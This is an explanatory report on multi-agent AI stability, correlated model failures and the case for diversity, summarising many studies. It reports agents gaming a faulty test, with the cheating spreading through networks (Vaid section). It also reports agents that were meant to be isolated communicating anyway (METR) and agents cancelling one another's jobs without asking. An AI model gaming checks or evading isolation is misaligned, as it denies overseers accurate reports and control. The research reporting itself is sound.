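The strong checker is still responding to an error of 10 after the agent has passed the truth, so it pushes the agent far to the other side. The next correction is larger still. Correction works in this case only if β is below about 0.618. The limit is 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.35 with a delay of four.

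Group size matters if the agents' own messages also arrive late, because the pull they exert on one another then counts towards the same limit. Suppose every agent reads every other with a delay of two rounds and closes 5 percent of the gap to each of them per round. A group of six uses up 0.30 of the 0.618 limit, which leaves room for a correction strength of about 0.32. A group of 12 uses up 0.60, and a group of 13 is unstable even without a checker. This assumes that each agent compares the others' old positions with its own old position rather than its current one, which may not be true of real agents.

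Both models are linear, so like May's they predict when an error starts to grow but not where it ends up. Itkin simulated a version in which the correction levels off for large errors, and this version began to oscillate at the predicted strength, to within the spacing of the trials.

The tests with language models are less clear. In one, agents estimated numbers and a program calculated the corrections. The agents' errors varied more at the longer delay in five of six models, though Itkin calls this analysis exploratory. A separate study of 400 factual questions couldn't establish whether errors varied more or less with a longer delay, largely because the agents often declined to answer. There is good reason to keep checks fast and moderate, but nobody has shown that ordinary fact-checking destabilises a group of agents.

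### Links that remove errors

Links can also carry the information that removes an error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, studied 40 agents searching for a hidden answer. Each wrong hypothesis that survives a round branches into b new ones. Each agent hears test results from d others, and each result has a chance q of ruling out a given wrong hypothesis. From one round to the next, the number of wrong hypotheses is therefore multiplied by about

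b(1 − q)^d

With b = 2 and q = 0.125, the factor is 1.03 with five links and 0.90 with six. Adding the sixth link turns slow growth into decline, so in this case the better-connected group is more stable.

Agents that followed fixed rules matched the predicted number of links closely in three kinds of task, but language-model agents matched it only partly. Some language-model agents didn't pass on their results, and some followed one another to the same candidates or chose strategies that were better for themselves than for the group. So the effect of an extra link depends on what agents send through it, which May's S, C and σ don't measure.

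### What happens when researchers add agents

A direct test of May's claim would involve adding agents while holding constant the connectance and how strongly agents influence one another, then disturbing the group and checking whether it recovers. None of the following experiments did that, though two systematically varied the number of agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent rounds, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree. The researchers recorded how four language models responded to every possible memory, then used those responses to simulate groups of up to thousands of agents.

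Almost all the groups agreed on one word. In small groups, early luck could decide which word won. As groups grew, luck mattered less, until the same word won every time. The group size needed for this was as few as two agents in one case and around 10,000 in another. The winning word wasn't always the one agents preferred on their own. Single agents based on the Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

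These groups became more predictable as they grew, though often more biased as well. With two of the word pairs, however, large Llama groups reached agreement less often than small ones. May's condition doesn't predict that these groups would become less stable as they grew, because each agent took part in only about two exchanges per round regardless of group size, so its total exposure to the others stayed the same.

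In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of the same model discuss a question for three rounds. Each agent read the whole conversation so far, so its exposure to the others grew with the group. The first agent then wrote the final answer. With large models, accuracy tended to rise with the first few added agents and then fall. On logical reasoning questions, one model's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

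The group's output also became less consistent as agents joined. Beyond some number of agents, it could become more consistent again, but only because the group kept failing in the same way, which Li and colleagues call "pseudo-stability". Longer conversations might confuse a model, so they padded all conversations to the same length, but the rise and fall remained.

That looks more like May's prediction but doesn't test it, because consistent output is a different property from recovery after a disturbance. The decline could simply come from agents repeating and contradicting one another. The samples were also small. In abstract algebra, with the padded conversations, accuracy peaked at 73 percent with four agents and was 65 percent with eight, a difference of four answers out of 51 (17 questions asked three times each).

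### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the test, which the instructions forbade. Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated.

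Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on its problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without being told whether the system had accepted that code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

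Only six agents could see the planted agent's code, about 3 percent of the 191 that weren't planted, so it can't have directly caused most of the first 11 percent to cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted the others. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 percent of agents cheated when they could see the work of six honest teammates who had all failed the test, compared with none when there was no earlier work to see.

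Group size by itself made little difference. When agents had no earlier work to look at, 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256, and 0 of 155 in teams of seven. Cheating spreads by contagion, so it is closer to Jamshidi's model than to May's. In a larger network it can spread to more agents, but whether each agent cheats depends on what its neighbours do.

Contagion also has different remedies. Rejecting a cheat wasn't enough, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though a reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. Warnings worked better. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12 percent, compared with 30 percent without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The model also made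 a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A team can also fail without anything spreading. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms.

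Single agents mostly favoured safety, but teams of the same model often didn't. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. But greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

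The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all models, but only about 4 points higher among runs that were alike in these three respects. This explanation fits the news task less well.

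| Change to the sepsis team | Average gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points, possibly by chance |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer in charge of safety, with power to change any file | 26 points |
| The safety lead and the specification together | 32 points |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and for these two tasks they compared only one agent with a team of nine, so the results don't show whether a team of 50 would do worse than a team of nine. They do show poor teamwork, and clearly assigning responsibility within a team of the same size remedied it.

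### When the number of agents can change

In all of these studies, researchers fixed the number of agents in advance. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens when a population of agents can add to itself. If each agent works alone, their growth equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds. As before, κ stands for additions after a success, μ for losses and τ for the length of an attempt. Size multiplies gains and losses equally, so the population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below, however large it is.

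When agents cooperate, p(N) replaces q. Because p(N) rises with the number of agents, it creates the critical population size described earlier. A small group could then shrink in every test, even though a larger group of identical agents would grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose increasing the population gradually under controlled conditions and re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models.

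Unlike May's instability, this one requires only that cooperation gets more effective as the population grows and that each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. If each success instead added at most a fixed number k, the population could not keep growing beyond k/μ, because losses would catch up with gains. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy.

### Stability as a safety principle

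Safety guidance has started to treat interactions between agents as a separate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One of them, "multi-agent stability", means resilience against failures caused by interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and should work out how errors could build up or pass between them. Companies that deploy agents should test them together, even if each one has passed its own safety tests.

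The experiments support that last recommendation, since both Vaid's agents and the nine-agent teams behaved much worse together than alone. But the principle uses a much broader idea of stability than May's, and it includes no way to measure stability and no size at which a group becomes unsafe. Casper and Mindermann describe it as one of the newest principles in the field. Some of the measures they list limit quantities that matter in the theory. Anthropic, for example, caps the number of agents that can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate tasks to further agents. Limits on communication are harder to rely on. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

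## How alike are today's AI systems, and do they fail together?

AI systems fail together more often than independent systems would, even when they come from different companies. Many of them also run on the same few base models. It is less clear how unusual these shared failures are, because few studies compare AI systems with people, who also tend to make the same mistakes.

### How many base models are in use?

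*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on three families of base model: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions were Chinese agents. The index leaves out specialised agents and most products of small companies, so the full market may be more varied.

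Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer an alternative, and the most popular ones are now Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. But Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads and was the base for 69 percent of the new adaptations published in February 2026. That is a larger share than the 44 percent held by the previous leader, Meta's Llama, in August 2024.

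Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single download. Other data also suggest concentration, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads became less concentrated for years and then more concentrated again in 2025. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up half of all open-weight choices in research papers that used a single model family.

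American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb told congressional investigators that customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). These models may add less variety than their origin suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and a model trained on another's answers may also learn its mistakes. One has to compare models' behaviour to find out how different they are.

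### How often do models make the same mistake?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
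|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

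The chance figures assume that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong answer, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and three-quarters of the models that miss it choose the same one, while the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both miss the question will then agree 59 percent of the time. An agreement rate of 60 percent is therefore weak evidence that models share something in their training. The cause hardly matters to anyone using one model to check another, because the check fails whenever both give the same wrong answer.

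Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 percent and would pick the same wrong answer on another 0.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is 0.46. Two models with 50 percent accuracy that also agree on 90 percent have a similarity of 0.85, because they would agree on only a third of questions by chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

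Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures, because more capable models make fewer mistakes overall. The questions they still miss are probably hard for every model. Some may have an error in the answer key, which would make two correct models appear to share a mistake.

Similarity also biases AI judges. Nine models graded the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions, and they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Using a judge from another company helps only if that judge makes different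 mistakes from the model it grades.

### How many independent systems do ten models amount to?

The formula for the portfolio effect can turn correlation into a more intuitive number. If n systems have an average correlation of ρ between their failures, their average performance is only as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. For ten models with ρ = 0.5, this effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

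| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 60 percent from Helm describes only cases where both models have already failed, so we can't use it as ρ, which describes how often they fail on the same cases. If two models each fail on 10 percent of cases, they both fail on 1 percent when their failures are independent and on 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. With more than two models, ρ doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once, which is often what we most want to know.

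### Do models also have the same ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 requests that have no single correct answer, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the 25 models they examined most closely, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of a Qwen model (0.82).

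These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Two answers to the same request, such as two metaphors about time, share a topic and a format even if their ideas are different. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

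Schaeffer's team also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80 percent of the answers compared it to a river. The rest compared it to things like pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Different prompts produced more varied answers. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also think of a river first.

### Which differences go with separate failures?

Two models can word their answers differently and still fail on the same problems. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested which kind of difference between models predicts that they will fail on different problems. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended requests like those in the Hivemind study, then checked how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

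Their measure uses a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two answers have patterns in common, the program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. The distance between them is

(size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

where all sizes are after compression. If each answer takes up 100 bytes and the two together take up 150, the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the characters in each answer to estimate how much of the distance came merely from which characters it contained, and removed that part.

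After allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning, pairs of models with a greater compression distance shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict separate failures when the researchers allowed only for accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs closest in compression distance and 0.09 for the most distant, so even the least similar models failed together more than chance predicts.

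Unlike Kim's, this chance level allows for tempting wrong answers, but it doesn't fully allow for differences in question difficulty. The correlation of −0.22 is also weak, and nobody has yet tested whether choosing models by this measure makes a group more reliable. The approach still seems right. Tieman and Markou compare it to response diversity in ecology.

### People whom every system misjudges

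If one speech recogniser can't understand someone's accent, they can switch to another, unless the others fail on the same accent. Rishi Bommasani, Connor Toups and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get the same result from every system. They studied nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that, in every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than expected. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

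They also compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than expected on darker skin, and slightly less often than expected on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people, but two doctors are a small sample.

Kim's team simulated the same problem in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none, roughly the share expected if only five or six firms had chosen independently. If all the firms used one model, 75 percent would get none. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since 20 perfect judges would also choose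 the same quarter. The simulation measures how much the firms' rejections overlap, but not how many of them were mistakes.

### Programs written separately

Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and using the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even though the programmers had not communicated.

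Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained that this can happen because some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails 1 percent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01 percent of inputs, but they both fail on 0.5 percent, 50 times as often.

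In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an initial screening. Of those 48, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

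Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. The shared failures therefore came from a difficult part of the task, as they had with human programmers, and changing the tool or language did not remove them.

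Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting did not correct a geometrical mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

AI now both writes code and checks it, so Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring independence for each pair of writer and checker. The measure is the share of the writer's flaws that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses among flaws from other sources. If a checker misses 30 percent of the writer's flaws and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1. Ghanem argues that buying the two models from different companies does not guarantee independence, because both may have learned from the same public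 code.

### Agents that choose different methods

Copies of one model don't always behave alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used the same data as 73 human research teams that had already studied the question. Codex chose about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex, and none of either agent's statistical models exactly matched a human team's. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

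This is good evidence that AI does not always narrow the range of approaches, at least when a task leaves many choices open. It isn't evidence that errors are independent, because the question has no agreed answer to judge errors against. Codex also used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs. When the two agents combined several survey questions into one scale, their results differed from the human results in the same direction.

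It was easier to get the agents to agree on conclusions than on methods. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its verdicts supporting it rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates barely changed. An instruction given to every copy can therefore lead them all to the same wrong conclusion, even when their analyses differ.

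## Does making AI systems more varied make the whole safer?

Variety makes a group of AI systems safer when serious harm requires many of them to fail at once, and it seems to help models that keep learning from one another's output. It doesn't help when a single failure can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes from how the systems interact. A varied group also costs more and is harder to test.

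### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

People usually object to monocultures because a rare event could hit a weak point that every member shares and cause a disaster. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm without such a disaster, even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own staff or with an algorithm that both can buy. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. The two firms' staff make independent errors, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

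Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 10 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking lists them in that order, and a bad one puts the best candidate last. A firm's staff produce a bad ranking 20 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 10 percent of the time:

| What the firms use | Chance that neither hires the best candidate | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 4% | 53 |
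| One uses the algorithm | 2% | 58.5 with the algorithm, 49.5 with staff |
| Both use the algorithm | 10% | 50 |

If the firms rank candidates separately, the second can hire the person the first overlooked, but if both use the algorithm's ranking, they overlook the same person. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 50 instead of 53.

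Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of staff accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided the rankings meet two conditions. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than by sharing its rival's, if both rankings are equally accurate, and it must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. One standard model of ranking errors always meets these conditions. In another, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

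The losses they calculated are modest, about 4 percent in one case and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in a case with three firms. A good enough algorithm also removes the problem. In the example above, both firms gain from sharing an algorithm that ranks badly less than 4 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. This result is reassuring about the average hire, but less so about applicants whom every firm rejects.

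### Models that train on one another's output

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having several different models slows the knowledge loss that Gilestro studied in models trained on earlier models' output.

The researchers started with 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided the same collection of text equally among them, so each of 16 models learned from a sixteenth of it. After training, every model wrote continuations of passages from its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, then divided it equally among the models as training data for the next round. They repeated the process for ten rounds and measured how well the models, on average, predicted a fixed set of human-written text.

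The best number of models rose with the number of rounds. Judged by performance over all rounds so far, a single model was best for the first three rounds in one model family and the first two in another. Over ten rounds, four models were best in both families. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved while the single model got much worse. When Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds with one of the families, the best number kept rising. With models almost three times as large, the best number over ten rounds was 16, partly because a single large model deteriorated more.

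Their explanation is that a model has little to learn from text it could have written itself, and that training on such text reinforces its errors. Text from a model with a different background may contain something new. But a model in a larger group also trains on less machine-written text each round, which helps once that text has become poor. The main experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

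Hodel and West do this better in a smaller comparison. They paired two models from different families and gave both the same text. Each model did better with the other as a partner than with a copy of itself, so the gain can't simply have come from a better family improving the other's results. They also report that adding more similar models did not prevent the decline.

Developers don't usually replace all their human-written text with machine-written text. When the researchers kept 10 percent human-written text in every round, the models did better, especially the single one, and the gap between groups narrowed. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds. Human-written text and variety therefore seem to protect against some of the same loss. We don't know how much variety would help models thousands of times larger with plenty of human-written text.

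### The dispute over Windows

Computer security experts had a similar argument two decades earlier. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows and so had the same flaws. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could spread quickly because the next computer it reached would probably have those flaws too. They argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that also works on the spares. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

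One reply was that diversity costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchases, operation and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design fault.

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later criticised its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and security software. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that one system secured by experts was far safer than two run by less expert staff, and that using two systems adds little diversity while giving attackers more ways in.

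The last objection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose each operating system has a 10 percent chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers take over every computer running it, independently of the others:

| Operating systems, in equal shares | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall | Average share of computers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
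| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged and replaces rare total failures with more frequent partial ones. This helps if losing everything at once is much worse than losing a part several times, as with the banks that failed together, but it makes things worse if an attacker who gets into one computer can use it to reach the rest. Likewise, ten different AI models are safer than ten copies if they vote on a decision, but more dangerous if any one of them can give away a password they all share.

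Whether variety makes a system safer also depends on the kind of attack. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to give its desktop computers almost identical software. The participants concluded that the plan would protect against attacks that exploit mistakes in how people set up a computer, because experts could prepare one configuration carefully. But it would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more damaging. They recommended going ahead and adding diversity automatically, by having each computer rearrange its programs in memory at random. An attack designed for one copy would then probably fail on the next, though it might still crash the program.

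This kind of randomisation is now standard, while the 50 percent limit remained a proposal. However, randomisation cannot help when the shared fault is not an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit more than 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024, *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*). An article published in ProMarket after the outage still used the Air Force workshop to argue that a concentrated market with automatic diversity can be an effective defence. The article is right about some attacks, but the outage was the sort of shared failure that Geer's side had wanted to limit.

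Another option is to add variety only where a shared fault would stop everything. An author writing for USENIX, a computing association, recalls an employer that used several kinds of router, with different chips, so that a fault in one kind could not disable the whole network.

AI models have no obvious equivalent of random memory layouts. Randomising the layout works because an attack often depends on exactly where things are in memory, whereas a false belief that a model picked up in training is the same in every copy. AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, but the missile-interceptor experiment found that different versions of a program often contain the same mistake.

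### What variety doesn't fix

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways a company's agents can fail as a group. Only one, monoculture collapse, comes directly from agents being alike. In the other five, agents pass on errors, misunderstand messages, go along with one another, misjudge what others know, or pursue goals that clash. Using different models might make agents less likely to go along with a shared mistake, but could also make misunderstandings more common.

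Making a group more varied can also mean adding worse members. For example, replacing half of a group of Claude Opus 5.5 agents with the OpenAI model that cheated readily in Vaid's experiments would make the group more varied but probably less honest.

Then there is the cost of coordination. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings where people shared something limited. The agents in a team could send one another messages. With Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the settings were:

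| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for adding code | Value of code added in time, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

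In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals, bookings and trips, and one person in each group made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent took some action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of 16. Agents running other models often cancelled or cut back one another's jobs without asking. In the group bookings, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time.

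These problems come from agents having separate goals and separate information. Each team ran on a single model, so the study doesn't show whether mixing models would make coordination harder. It also measured ordinary performance, not how far the effects of a bad decision spread. A single agent that misjudges its priorities can fail all its users at once, whereas a bad decision by one of several agents need not affect everyone.

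Much of the gap was also avoidable. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent without them. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, but teams of 16 did not. In the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. The request was then honoured in 73 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when they reran the cases without the block.

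A little variety can make coordination easier. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Agents based on OpenAI's Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when every agent in a group received the same number in its instructions, and 7.3 when each received a different number. The overall share of requests for the most popular resource hardly changed, so the different numbers probably helped each group split up more evenly. Another model, Haiku, always chose the same resource whatever numbers it received. For models that do respond to the numbers, varying the inputs can prevent crowding without using different models.

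Using more models requires more testing. A company that uses one model has one pairing to test, the model with copies of itself. With five models there are 15 pairings, including each model with itself, and with ten there are 55. Whenever one of the ten changes, ten pairings need testing again, and these tests could still miss problems that arise only in larger groups.

### Should anyone pay for variety?

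The hiring model suggests why buyers might choose too little variety. Each firm gains from using the most accurate algorithm but bears only part of the harm when firms' choices become alike. Whether governments should step in depends on how large that harm is and whether they can tell which differences matter.

Hodel and West propose making developers disclose more about their models and training data, monitoring how similar models are, and encouraging a wider variety of them. Ways to encourage variety could include subsidies for specialised models trained on less common data, and limits on the dominance of any one model. They give an example from finance, where the United States exempts credit unions from federal tax.

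To measure variety, they use a formula from ecology,

D = e^(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of model i. The exponent is MacArthur's old measure of stability, with models in place of energy routes. Three models with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent count as 2.8 equally common models.

They would count as 2.8 even if all three failed on exactly the same cases. A limit on market share, like the one proposed for Windows, also ignores whether models fail together. If two models each have half the market and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent models by the earlier formula. Participants in the Air Force workshop had also found no measure of diversity that predicted which attacks a system would resist. A regulator would do better to test models on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together, because joint failure is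 the danger it wants to reduce.

Subsidising small models would do little to diversify the shared training data unless many people used them or developers deliberately gave their text more weight. In the experiment, every model contributed equally to that data. If one model instead writes 97 percent of the text and three specialised ones write 1 percent each, D is only 1.2. Subsidies could still be worthwhile for the communities that small models serve.

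Variety is easiest to justify where one AI system checks another. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises companies to treat unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign, and to combine differently trained models with fixed rules and human reviewers. A company can follow this advice without replacing the model it uses for most of its work.
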